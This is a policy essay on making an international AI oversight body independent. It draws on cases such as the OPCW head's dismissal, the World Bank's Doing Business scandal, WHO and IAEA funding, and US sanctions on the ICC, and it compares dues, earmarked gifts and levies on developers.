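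By early 2002 the United States wanted José Bustani removed as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). American officials accused him of mismanaging the budget and of acting without consulting members. Bustani believed the real reason was Iraq. He had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while the US government was building a case that only force would disarm it. In March the United States asked the Executive Council, the group of governments that supervises the staff, for a vote of no confidence, but did not get the required two thirds. It then called a special session of all the members. The United States paid 22 percent of the budget, and delegates worried that it would stop paying. On April 22, 48 governments voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted against and 43 abstained.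 Abstentions did not count, so the votes of about a third of the members were enough to dismiss him.

The treaty provided for appointing a director-general but had no provision for dismissing one. Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the ILO, the UN's labor agency, which hears employment disputes for many international organizations. In July 2003 the tribunal set the dismissal aside. It reasoned that a fixed term protects the head's independence only if the governments that made the appointment cannot end it at will. It awarded him the pay he would have earned until 2005 and 50,000 euros in damages. By then his successor had been in office for a year, and the United States had invaded Iraq.

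Tavadian cites the judgment among the rulings that tie the independence of staff to the proper functioning of their organization. Bustani won a complete legal victory, but it came fifteen months after his dismissal, too late to protect him, and the OPCW paid the damages rather than the governments that dismissed him. An AI treaty could protect the head earlier by listing the grounds for dismissal, such as serious misconduct or incapacity, and by requiring an independent panel to find that one of them applies before any vote. The head should stay in office until the panel reports, and the majority should be a share of all members, not just those voting, because cautious governments tend to abstain. These rules would make it nearly impossible to remove a head who is merely mediocre.

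### One long term or two short ones

A government that wants to remove a head can usually wait for the term to end and oppose reappointment. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other fourteen members of the Security Council supported him. An executive head who knows this history and hopes for reappointment might hesitate, with two years left in the term, to declare that an American or Chinese model has crossed a danger threshold.

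Judges on the WTO's Appellate Body had four-year terms, renewable once. In 2016 the United States refused to reappoint a judge whose rulings it disliked. It then blocked every new appointment, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case. The consensus rule that had protected the judges' decisions also let any one member block an appointment. Heldt and colleagues list refusal to reappoint among the standard ways governments punish international staff, but note that the Trump administration may simply have wanted to paralyze the court.

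A head who serves one long, non-renewable term does not need to please governments to win reappointment, and so can publish unwelcome findings throughout the term. The president of the European Central Bank serves a single term of eight years, and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court a single term of nine. Campaigners for UN reform have asked for a single seven-year term for the Secretary-General.

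There are also good arguments for a renewable term. Governments that cannot replace a bad head after four years will be more cautious about whom they appoint, and the safe choice is someone with no record of defying anyone. A renewable term also keeps a good head in office and lets members reward performance, which is useful in an organization whose work is new. A single term still leaves the head with some incentive to please governments, because the head will want a job afterwards, perhaps from the government at home. Pressure over reappointment can also fail. The United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei at the IAEA but dropped its opposition in 2005 after finding too little support among other governments.

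A single term looks better for the head of an AI body, who would have to make a few judgments that a very powerful member strongly opposes. Six or seven years would be long enough to build up the staff, and short enough that a poor choice would not last through several generations of models. The treaty should also state what happens when governments cannot agree on a successor. A majority vote after a fixed deadline, with a deputy serving until then, would prevent any one member from blocking an appointment, as the United States did with the Appellate Body. Powerful states may refuse to accept such a clause, in which case the fallback is to let the outgoing head stay on until the members appoint someone.

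### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM immediately needed experts on these weapons, and nearly all of them worked for governments, which lent them and kept paying most of their salaries. The rest of the money came from donations and frozen Iraqi assets, and later from a share of Iraq's oil sales. The arrangement got results quickly, and UNSCOM supervised the destruction of most of Iraq's chemical arsenal.

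It also made it unclear whom the inspectors were working for. UNSCOM's deputy head, Charles Duelfer, came from the US State Department. A French diplomat joined the leadership after UNSCOM's head met the French foreign minister, while China and Russia offered experts whom UNSCOM did not appoint. In 1999 press reports alleged that American intelligence operatives had used UNSCOM's equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, later described a meeting at which a CIA official approved sharing UNSCOM's aerial photographs with Israel. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, partly to obstruct them, and the reports made the accusation credible to governments that had not believed it.

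In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were to be UN employees, bound by Article 100 and drawn from as many countries as possible. Buyers of Iraqi oil paid into an account that the UN controlled, and 0.8 percent of the revenue went to UNMOVIC. No government could cut off that money by changing its mind, and Iraq, which was in effect paying for its own inspection, had no say in how UNMOVIC spent it. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's chairman. He hired and trained a roster of several hundred people from dozens of countries, and he insisted that his staff accept intelligence from governments without giving any in return.

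Iraq did not let the new inspectors in until November 2002. They carried out 731 inspections before withdrawing in March 2003, days before the American-led invasion. They reported no evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons programs, though they could not account for all of its old stocks. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles. UNMOVIC's findings were closer to the truth than those of much better-funded intelligence services, though sixteen weeks of inspections under the threat of war are a short test. Its independence also had drawbacks and limits. It spent years training people, while critics in Washington complained that the UN was discarding UNSCOM's experience. It still relied on governments for intelligence and surveillance flights, and its findings did not stop the war.

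The UN's peacekeeping department had a less dramatic version of the same problem in the 1990s, when it was short of money and accepted more than a hundred military officers free of charge, mostly from rich countries. Developing countries objected that they could not afford to lend anyone and were losing influence over missions to which they sent many of the soldiers. In 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase the officers out. Tavadian observes that organizations funded by voluntary contributions are especially likely to accept loaned staff, because they cannot afford their own.

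An AI body will have the same reasons to borrow staff. Governments with AI testing institutes employ some of the few people outside the companies who can do the work, and a two-year loan would cost the body little. Loans also keep skills current and give governments officials who know the body from inside. Secondment would be safer if the body paid the salaries itself, kept lent staff away from tests of models from their own country, and limited them to a small share of the testing team. But a ministry at home would still decide their next promotion, so lent staff should not write or sign findings.

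### Careers or a seven-year limit

The OPCW has no career staff. Its members limited most professional employees to seven years, usually an initial contract of three years followed by shorter extensions. They wanted to keep the organization from becoming old and self-protective, and regular departures also free up posts for nationals of countries that hold few. Weiss (2009), a UN scholar and former UN employee, similarly called in a lecture for a secretariat "with greater turnover and younger and more mobile staff".

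The seven-year limit removes experienced staff at a predictable rate. In September 2013 Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons within months, and the OPCW's Executive Council had to authorize the secretariat to rehire, at short notice, inspectors whose terms had recently expired. A limit also changes how people behave before they leave, because someone in year six is looking for the next job, often with a government and, in an AI body, perhaps with a developer. Short extensions within the seven years may do more harm than the limit itself, since an inspector whose contract is up for renewal has a reason to please whoever decides on it.

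Career contracts protect staff who deliver bad news, but also staff who have stopped learning. Chemical weapons inspectors often need twenty-year-old knowledge, while an AI evaluator who trained on the models of five years ago would have to relearn most of the job. Time limits therefore lose less expertise in AI, and recruits may prefer to stay only a few years anyway. The best arrangement is probably to give career posts to lawyers, auditors, security staff and the managers who maintain the testing standards, and to give evaluators a single contract of five to seven years with no extensions. The drawback is that this creates two classes of employee, and the permanent staff will tend to run the secretariat.

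### Pressure from inside: Doing Business

At the World Bank, the pressure on staff came from their own managers. From 2003 the Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual report that came to rank 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to start and run a company. Governments advertised good rankings and complained about poor ones. In 2017 the staff preparing the next edition found that China would fall from 78th place to 85th. Chinese officials had repeatedly told the Bank's leaders that they were unhappy with the ranking, and the Bank needed China's support for a large capital increase it was negotiating with its members.

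The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank's board hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and aides to the Bank's president had pressed staff to improve China's position. The staff considered changing the method, then altered several of China's data points, and China ranked 78th. Georgieva, who led the IMF by the time of the report, disputed the findings. The IMF's board reviewed them and decided they did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. An earlier internal audit had also found irregular changes to the 2020 edition's data on Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Members of the team told the investigators they had feared retaliation, and nearly three years passed before staff reported the problem internally. The Bank ended the series on the day it released WilmerHale's report.

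Bauer, Ege and Wagner had scored the World Bank's secretariat among the most powerful in their sample. That power did not help the analysts, because the officials who pressured them were responsible for the Bank's relations with its members. Article 100 would not have helped either, because managers who already know what a member wants do not need instructions. An AI body could face the same situation whenever it is negotiating its budget while testing a company based in one of its largest contributor countries.

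The remedy is to separate the people who raise money and manage governments from the people who sign the results. The head of testing could have a fixed term and report findings directly to the governing body. The secretariat could also log every change to a score after the first draft and have a complaints office outside the chain of command. Open data helps too. *Business Ready*, which replaced the Bank's *Doing Business* in 2024, publishes its underlying data so that outsiders can reproduce the scores. An AI body could not go that far, because detailed results on a model's skill with pathogens might help someone misuse it. It would instead need a second team, in a different department or a trusted national laboratory, to repeat the most important tests before anyone outside the testing staff sees the first scores.

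## Who pays for the organization

The World Bank's analysts came under pressure over China's ranking while the Bank was asking its members for capital. An organization that needs money has an incentive to please whoever can refuse it. The strength of that incentive, and who benefits from it, depend on whether the money comes from dues, gifts, fees or a tax.

### The kinds of income

The UN System Chief Executives Board (2024) sorts the income of UN organizations into four types. Assessed contributions are dues that members must pay on a scale their governing body approves. Core voluntary contributions are gifts the organization may spend as it sees fit, while earmarked contributions are gifts for a purpose the donor picks. Everything else comes from other activities, mostly fees for services. According to Devex's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*, the UN system received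 $41.4 billion in earmarked gifts in 2024, three times the $13.8 billion it received in dues. It also received $5.3 billion in gifts without earmarks and $5.3 billion from other activities.

A levy is a compulsory charge on companies in proportion to something they own, buy or produce. Unlike a fee, a levy applies whether or not a company wants anything from the organization. Few international bodies charge one, though a study for the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung suggests fees and levies as possible sources of UN income.

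The UN bases each member's dues on national income, with discounts for poor and indebted countries, and caps any one member's share at 22 percent of the total. The United States pays the maximum, and China pays about 20 percent. Many UN agencies use nearly the same scale.

### Refusing to pay

Members are legally obliged to pay dues, but the penalty for not paying is mild. A UN member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two full years' dues, and the WHO has a similar rule. In May 2026, nine WHO members were under suspension from voting (Sassmannshausen, *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*, 2026). A large payer can do without one vote among nearly two hundred for much longer than a secretariat can do without a fifth of its income.

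The United States has used this advantage repeatedly. In 1985 it withheld dues from the WHO, partly to protest a program promoting cheap essential drugs. American pharmaceutical companies opposed the program but did not have to threaten the WHO themselves. In the 1990s the United States ran up large debts to the UN, and Congress offered to pay much of them if the UN reduced the American share. In December 2000 the General Assembly lowered the cap on any one member's share from 25 to 22 percent. In 2025 the United States withheld money meant for the UN Human Rights Council and began reviewing its contributions to every international organization, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Balancing Act* (2025).

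A government that withholds its contribution damages the programs it likes along with the ones it dislikes, and everyone can see that it has broken a promise.

### Choosing what gets done

Donors can earmark gifts without breaking a promise or winning a majority vote. *Funding Global Governance* (Daugirdas, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which the organization's program is the sum of the activities that individual donors choose. Members still vote on a budget, but it no longer determines much. Some donors have gone further, trying to stop the WHO from spending their gifts in countries those donors had sanctioned, or making a gift conditional on the WHO hiring their nationals to run the project.

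The risk of capture by funders is greatest when an organization sets standards or publicly judges its members' conduct, and an AI body would certainly do both. Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied more than 80 percent of the budget of the UN's counter-terrorism office, and commentators have linked this to the office's lack of interest in human rights abuses committed in the name of counter-terrorism. The link is plausible but hard to prove, because the office never has to explain why it did not criticize a government.

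A case from 2016 is better documented. The UN had listed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen among the forces that commit grave violations against children. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for counter-terrorism and humanitarian relief, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon took the coalition off the list. He told reporters he had weighed "the very real prospect that millions of other children would suffer grievously". Daugirdas suggests he could be frank because he was about to leave office. The threatened programs had nothing to do with the list, so a rule against earmarking money for the staff who compiled it would have made no difference. A donor to an AI body could pay for something harmless, such as training officials in poorer countries, and threaten to stop when the testers reached a conclusion it disliked.

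Since 2016 the WHO has had a written rule against taking money from private companies for its work on norms and standards, but it has no equivalent rule for governments. Its legal office screens the conditions in gift agreements, and individual managers try to avoid relying on one donor for a standard. The WHO publishes the names of donors and the amounts, but not the conditions, so outsiders cannot check how often the managers succeed. Daugirdas doubts that informal habits can hold when the people enforcing them also need the money, and argues that the WHO should first disclose its current practice and then write formal rules.

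From the start, an AI body could refuse all earmarked gifts for testing, standards and inspections, including gifts from governments, and publish every gift agreement in full. This would cost it substantial funding, because legislatures find a named project easier to defend than a general donation, and some donors who could not choose the purpose would give nothing.

### Temporary money hires temporary staff

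Ege and Bauer (2017), in *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, compared the finances and personnel of 15 UN agencies over time. Staff numbers rose with voluntary contributions. But the larger the share of an agency's income that came from voluntary contributions, the more it reduced its proportion of permanent staff in the following years, because managers do not make long-term appointments on the strength of short-term grants.

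The order of events suggests that the funding drives the contracts, not the reverse. The study measures autonomy only indirectly, through job security. Still, Bauer and Ege's index of secretariat autonomy includes the share of staff with open-ended contracts, so an agency that uses gifts to hire more people can see its score fall. Daugirdas adds that people on short contracts may believe in the organization's purpose but have little reason to protect it from a bad gift whose harm will appear years later. A UN inspection report found that about 45 percent of the people working for the UN system were not on staff contracts.

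*Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, by Heldt and Schmidtke, shows that financial rules are a poor guide to an organization's finances. Its dataset covers the EU, the IMF, the World Bank, the WHO, UNESCO and the WTO from their founding to 2015. Each organization can earn up to five points for the sources of income its rules allow, such as compulsory dues, fees, private gifts and taxes. The WHO and UNESCO scored high throughout, yet had far less money than the EU, whose rules were more restrictive. Scores hardly changed over the decades, even as incomes changed a great deal. By 2015 the WHO got almost 80 percent of its income from external sources, although it had not rewritten its rules.

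The WHO had 259 permanent staff at its founding in 1948 and 6,233 in 2015, but the number fell during the 2000s. Staff numbers at UNESCO and the IMF fell too, and the IMF does not rely on donations, so dependence on donors cannot fully explain the declines. Six organizations are also too few to support general rules. Heldt and Schmidtke's index, like Lall's, would give an AI body a higher score for accepting developers' donations.

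### The WHO's attempt to raise its dues

Dues covered nearly half of the WHO's spending around 1990, but by 2020–21 they covered 16 percent of its approved program budget. Margaret Chan, then director-general, complained in 2012 that voluntary money "lets resources drive priorities". The members responded in 2013 by approving the whole budget, including the part donors paid for, with a ceiling on each category of work. A ceiling can stop donors from overfunding a popular category, but it cannot make anyone fund a neglected one. The secretariat also asked donors for money without earmarks, which made up 4 percent of voluntary contributions in 2016–17.

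In 2022 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to raise their dues in steps to cover half of its core budget by 2030–31. They approved a 20 percent increase for 2024–25 and another for 2026–27 (WHO, 2025).

On January 20, 2025, between those two increases, the United States announced that it would leave WHO. By the end of March, according to WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025), the secretariat had reduced the dues it expected for the two-year period from $1,148 million to $887 million because it doubted that the United States would pay its share. It had also lost $259 million in unspent American gifts.

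The WHO still had funding for 96 percent of its core programs, but it was $317 million short of what it needed for salaries. Donors had given most of the money for particular purposes, and the secretariat could not move it. The health coverage programs, which include popular work on specific diseases, had 102 percent of their budget, while the emergency programs had 60 percent. Before the secretariat had distributed all of the funds, headquarters had 120 percent of its budget and the Americas office had 57 percent. Dues and other flexible money pay a large part of salaries, so losing them leads to job cuts even when total funding hardly falls.

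In January 2026 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, estimated that the organization had reduced the number of people it would have to dismiss from about 3,000 to 1,241, according to the *WHO Director-General's opening remarks* (2026). Retirement and other voluntary departures accounted for 1,162 of the difference, and the increase in dues had saved about 600 posts. These are the WHO's own estimates, and Tedros had campaigned for the increase, but the reasoning is sound. By March 13, 2026, 2,507 staff had left, nearly half of them because the WHO had abolished their posts, as Sassmannshausen reported. The WHO had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and expected to have about 7,360 by mid-2026. These counts omit more than 8,000 consultants and other non-staff workers whom it engaged in 2024, according to *WHO Cutting Up to 25% of Staff by June 2026* (Fletcher, 2025).

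According to the Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*, dues made up only 17 percent of the WHO's core budget in 2024–25, almost the same share as before the reform, and donors had tightly earmarked 91 percent of voluntary contributions. The dues share should be higher in 2026–27, partly because the WHO adopted a smaller budget than it had planned. After the second increase, dues come to about $1.38 billion, which is 33 percent of the adopted core budget of $4.2 billion but would have been 26 percent of the planned $5.3 billion. Anderson (2025), in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*, gives a share of 40 percent, which is too high for dues of that size. The secretariat has also modeled its dues without the 22 percent assessed to the United States, which lowers the share to about 26 percent.

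Compulsory dues did not protect the WHO from a member that was willing to leave, and late payment made things worse. According to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*, the WHO had received about 70 percent of its 2025 dues. The United States owed three-quarters of the missing money, and another 46 members had not paid within the year. Argentina had also given notice of withdrawal, and in February 2026 the WHO's board was reviewing both countries' notices (UN News, 2026).

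The reform gave the remaining members a way to respond together to the American departure. In May 2025, with that departure already under way, they approved the second increase and no government objected. This would have been much harder if they had been starting from scratch. The drawback is a new concentration of funding, because China will now pay the largest share of dues. The members will decide on the next increase in May 2027.

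### Inspections paid for by dues

The International Atomic Energy Agency is an example of a verification body funded mainly by member dues. Its statute treats the cost of safeguards (inspections and related checks) as an administrative expense that members share. In the mid-2020s, safeguards cost around €160 million a year, somewhat more than a third of the regular budget of just over €400 million. The United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget. Poorer members pay a reduced rate for safeguards, and richer members make up the difference. Companies that run nuclear power plants pay the agency nothing.

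This prevents donors from controlling the inspection plan, since a member cannot use its dues to buy extra inspections of a rival. The weakness is that the budget is hard to increase. From the mid-1980s the main contributors held it flat after inflation, and they agreed to a substantial real increase only in 2003, although the inspectors had taken on much new work in between. An AI body with a budget frozen for eighteen years would have only enough money for the testers it needed several generations of models earlier.

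The International Atomic Energy Agency also takes voluntary contributions on top of its members' dues. In many years these bring in tens of millions of euros for safeguards, and they pay for equipment, research and unexpected jobs. The agency estimated that monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran would cost €9.2 million a year, and it relied on voluntary money to get started. Unexpected jobs are the most likely to be politically sensitive, and they arrive after members have fixed the budget. A contingency fund paid from dues would work better, if governments could be persuaded to vote for money with no stated purpose.

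### Money from the industry being overseen

The European Medicines Agency evaluates new drugs for the EU. Fees from drug companies supply about 90% of its income, which was a little under half a billion euros in 2024. EU law fixes the fees, and a company owes them whether the agency's experts recommend its drug or reject it. The European Commission, which receives none of the money, makes the final decision on each drug. Governments hold most of the seats on the agency's management board, and the industry has none.

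These rules have worked reasonably well. In June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against the advice of its outside experts. The European Medicines Agency's experts rejected the drug that December, although their agency depends far more on fees than the FDA does. One case doesn't prove that the rules work, but it shows that an agency that depends on fees can reject a very valuable product. The agency has done less well at managing its experts' private interests. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors found that none of the four EU agencies it examined managed conflicts of interest adequately, though it rated the medicines agency's rules among the most developed.

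Fees can influence a regulator through the terms attached to them, even if no one threatens a reviewer. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for deadlines on its reviews, and the agency renegotiates the terms with the industry every five years. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If the study was right, the harm came from the promise of faster reviews, which an AI developer waiting to release a model would also want very much.

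The IFRS Foundation, a private non-profit organization, houses the board that writes the accounting rules used in more than 140 jurisdictions. It has no power to charge anyone, so it asks for contributions. During the 2010s, roughly a quarter to a third of these came from the large audit firms, whose business involves applying the rules. Trustees raise the money so that the people writing the rules do not have to, and the foundation publishes a list of contributors. The board debates in public, and since 2009 a group of public authorities has approved trustee appointments.

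The danger was clear before most of these protections existed. In 2001 the trustees of the foundation's predecessor asked the energy company Enron for $500,000 over five years. Enron's auditor reported in an email, later made public by a US Senate investigation, that an Enron executive wanted to know whether a gift would bring access to the process. The clearest failure since then came in October 2008, at the height of the banking crisis, when the board took only days to relax its rules on how banks value certain assets and skipped its usual public consultation. It was under pressure from the European Union, which could have written its own exception. The funding rules did not help, because the EU's power came from its ability to stop using the standards.

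American lawmakers went further after Enron. Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to fund the country's accounting standard-setter in proportion to their market value, even if they dislike its rules. This obligation is the main difference between a levy and the audit firms' contributions. It is also missing when developers hire their own outside testers, since a dissatisfied developer can hire someone else.

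### One budget under two systems

A levy on AI developers could work the same way, with each company paying in proportion to its computing power. The invented numbers below illustrate how such a levy would compare with dues.

Suppose the body spends $240 million a year, or $20 million a month, and keeps $60 million in reserve. Under the first system, 69 governments pay dues on a scale capped at 22 percent. Country A pays 22 percent, Country B pays 20, five others pay 8, 6, 5, 4 and 4, and the other 62 pay half a percent each. Under the second system, eight developers split the same bill according to the computing power they own or rent, paying 30, 22, 16, 12, 8, 5, 4 and 3 percent. The four largest have their headquarters in Country A. The companies paying 8 and 4 percent are in Country B, and the remaining two are in two other countries.

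Concentration is the sum of the payers' squared shares. It is 1 if a single payer covers everything and 0.01 if a hundred payers split the bill equally. For the dues it is 0.22² + 0.20² + 0.08² + 0.06² + 0.05² + 2 × 0.04² + 62 × 0.005², or about 0.106. If Country A stops paying, the body loses 22 percent of $20 million, or $4.4 million a month, and the $60 million reserve can cover the gap for 60 ÷ 4.4 = 13.6 months. This assumes that everyone else pays on time, which is optimistic given the WHO's experience.

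| | Dues from governments | Levy, counted by company | Levy, counted by home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payer's share | 22% | 30% | 80% |
| Concentration | 0.106 | 0.190 | 0.658 |
| Months the reserve lasts if that payer stops | 13.6 | 10 | 3.8 |

The levy is somewhat more fragile than the dues because it depends heavily on one government. It does protect the body from a company that wants to withhold money. Even the largest developer would owe only $72 million a year, which is small beside what such a company spends on data centers, and it would break the law by refusing to pay. But the law is Country A's, and if its government repealed the levy or told its companies not to pay, four-fifths of the income would disappear at once. This is a realistic worry. In January 2025 the US government declared that an international agreement on minimum corporate taxes had no force in the United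 States, and threatened to retaliate against countries whose taxes singled out American companies. Dues are less concentrated, though if Countries A and B both stopped paying, the reserve would last only seven months.

Much of the difference comes from the cap. Without it, a scale based on who has the most powerful AI would charge nearly the whole budget to one country, which would expect a matching say in how the staff spend it.

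An international body can collect a levy across borders. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, intergovernmental bodies that pay for damage from tanker spills, directly bill companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. The International Maritime Organization also sets its dues largely by the tonnage of ships, but it bills the countries where the ships are registered. The Funds' main difficulty is that they depend on governments to report who received how much oil, and some governments do not. An AI body that based a levy on computing power would have the same difficulty, because companies can rent computing power abroad or understate how much they have. But the body needs this information anyway, and the levy would give it a good reason to ask for it.

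A levy on AI companies should divide a fixed budget among them rather than charge a set price per unit of computing power. With a set price, the secretariat's income would rise whenever the industry built more data centers, and a recommendation to slow down would, if followed, cut the secretariat's budget.

A levy is probably best used to fill the reserve, while dues pay the salaries and running costs. In the example, a levy of $48 million a year on top of the dues would raise the reserve from $60 million to $240 million in under four years, and could then stop. If Country A later refused to pay its dues, the reserve could replace the missing money for about four and a half years, longer than an American presidential term. If Country A blocked the levy instead, no one would immediately lose their job. Governments short of money will want to spend the reserve or use it as a reason to reduce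 their dues, so the treaty would have to let the body draw on it only when a member fails to pay. The companies would also object to paying for a fund that makes it harder to cut off their overseer's money, and Country A's government might well agree with them before the treaty was signed.

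## Where the headquarters is

A government can disrupt an international organization it doesn't fund if it hosts the organization's offices, or if its country's companies run the organization's computers and bank accounts. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and genocide, is based in The Hague and has the support of its host state, the Netherlands. But since 2025 some of its officials have lost their email accounts and credit cards because of American sanctions, and in October 2026 the United States extended the sanctions to the whole court.

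### What a host state controls

An organization and its host state sign a headquarters agreement, a treaty that typically promises visas for delegates and staff, bars police from the building unless the executive head invites them in, and exempts the organization from taxes and most lawsuits. The details can weaken these promises. Johnson (2015), in *Location, Location, Location*, notes that the 1947 agreement with the United States gives the UN control of its New York site. But American law applies there, and American courts have jurisdiction, unless the agreement or the UN's convention on immunities provides otherwise.

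An AI body would need strong immunity, because a developer might sue over a damaging test result or a leaked secret. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that a 1945 American law gives international organizations the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued over commercial activities. Indian villagers had sued the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, over a power plant it helped finance. They eventually lost because most of the conduct had taken place in India. The UN has wider immunity under its own convention, and a treaty could give an AI body the same. But immunity also blocks claims by people an organization has harmed. American courts refused to hear the claims of Haitians who caught cholera after UN peacekeepers brought it to their country in 2010. A body that holds companies' secrets should therefore accept binding arbitration of claims against it.

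The host country's control of its border can also protect an organization. In 2022 the Dutch authorities turned away a Russian military intelligence officer who had obtained an internship at the International Criminal Court by posing as a Brazilian. In 2018 they caught four Russian intelligence officers next to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with a rented car containing equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The host's own intelligence service is harder to guard against. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the US National Security Agency had broken the encryption on the UN's internal video calls.

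The host country also supplies most of the clerks, guards and technicians. At an AI body, these local employees might include server administrators, who can often read more files than the executive head can.

### The thin research on location

Researchers have written little about whether an organization's location changes its decisions, but they know more about how it affects staffing. At the UN Secretariat, office location is one of the main influences on how many employees come from each country, along with political representation and diplomacy, though its importance varies by staff category. Nobody has shown whether the additional staff from a host country help its government.

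In 1945 C. Wilfred Jenks, an official of the International Labour Organization, advised governments to keep headquarters out of great powers and, less urgently, out of national capitals. Governments have often ignored the advice. Johnson counted 334 international organizations operating in 2000 and found that more than a quarter had their headquarters in five countries, all in Western Europe or North America. Nine Western democracies hosted 49 of the 55 global organizations. These counts are preliminary, do not control for good airports or stable currencies, and do not measure what hosts gain from headquarters.

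The history of the Food and Agriculture Organization suggests that moving a headquarters has limited effects. The organization moved from Washington to Rome partly because American meddling frustrated its staff, but Lall found that government delegates came to dominate its work in Rome anyway.

Governments act as if hosting is valuable. In its 2012 bid to host a new biodiversity panel, South Korea offered to pay more than half the operating budget and led every round of voting except the last, which Germany won. In 2013 Qatar offered to build, maintain and insure new premises for the International Civil Aviation Organization if it left Montreal for Doha. Qatar publicly complained about Canadian taxes and visas, but privately urged Middle Eastern governments to help it humiliate Canada over its support for Israel. Qatar withdrew the bid after Canada lobbied against it.

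The founders of an AI body should expect generous bids to host it, and should count any buildings, salaries and computing the host provides as contributions to the budget. A country that supplied half the budget in this way would have far more influence than a 22 percent cap on dues is meant to allow.

### Refused visas

The UN's headquarters agreement forbids American authorities to obstruct the travel of delegates and invited guests to the New York site, whatever the relations between their governments and the United States. When Congress approved the agreement, it added a reservation about national security, which American officials have cited when refusing visas. The UN's lawyers have disputed that the reservation allows such refusals.

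In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who was due to address the UN General Assembly. The Assembly voted 154 to 2 to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva, and Arafat spoke there in December. In August 2025 the United States denied or revoked the visas of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other officials before the Assembly's annual meeting. The Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video.

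Both refusals kept the delegations out of New York, where much of the bargaining happens in corridors and hotel rooms, although the speaker was still heard each time. The agreement provides for arbitration, but that can hardly produce a ruling before a meeting three weeks away. Moving a debate takes a vote and several thousand airline tickets, which would be hard to arrange for an emergency session about a dangerous AI model that might have to meet within days.

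A host can also keep out people whose exclusion nobody will put to a vote. If the body had its headquarters in the United States, a Chinese evaluator who waited a year for a visa would attract much less attention than an absent president. The headquarters agreement could set a deadline, perhaps ten days, after which any delegate or expert still without a visa may take part by secure link with full rights. The executive head could also have the power to move a meeting without asking the members. Neither rule has major drawbacks, although a video link is poorly suited to discussing secret test results.

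### How sanctions reached the International Criminal Court

The United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court and objects to its investigations of Americans and of allies, including Israel. On February 6, 2025, President Trump sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, by executive order. American companies that provide services to a sanctioned person risk heavy fines, and individuals who do so risk up to twenty years in prison.

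Khan then lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, and he could no longer use his British bank accounts. Court staff told Quell (*Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, 2025) that Microsoft had cancelled the address. Microsoft (2025) replied that it had never stopped or suspended services "to the ICC", but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of "its sanctioned official". In February 2026 a Microsoft vice-president, Hugh Milward, told British members of parliament that the court had made the decision (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). When one MP objected that Khan would hardly have given up the account without the sanctions, Milward agreed that the court had acted in response to them.

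Microsoft's account may well be accurate, since customers can disable their own users' access. But it is not very reassuring, because it would mean that the court disconnected its own prosecutor while its main software supplier was under legal pressure.

By December 2025 the United States had imposed sanctions on eleven officials of the International Criminal Court. Judges had credit cards cancelled and Google accounts closed (The Guardian, *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed*, 2026). Companies sometimes cut off more than the law requires, because they cannot tell exactly what it forbids and the penalties are severe. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* describes the court's dependence on American technology. In 2022 its prosecutors signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract for evidence-management software with Relativity, a Chicago company, and they stored evidence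 with a company in Boston. Herman von Hebel, who became the court's chief administrator in 2013, recalled that nobody then discussed the nationality of suppliers. He also thought that member states' insistence on "zero growth" budgets had harmed the court's computer security.

In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Osvaldo Zavala Giler, the official responsible, said the court had to reduce its dependence "even if this is expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term", as Brussels Signal (2025) reported. By September 2026 the court had stopped using Microsoft's software, paid staff months in advance and found stopgaps for banking and health insurance, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).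 But European suppliers could withdraw too. ProcoliX, a Dutch company that provided cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court that same month, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026).

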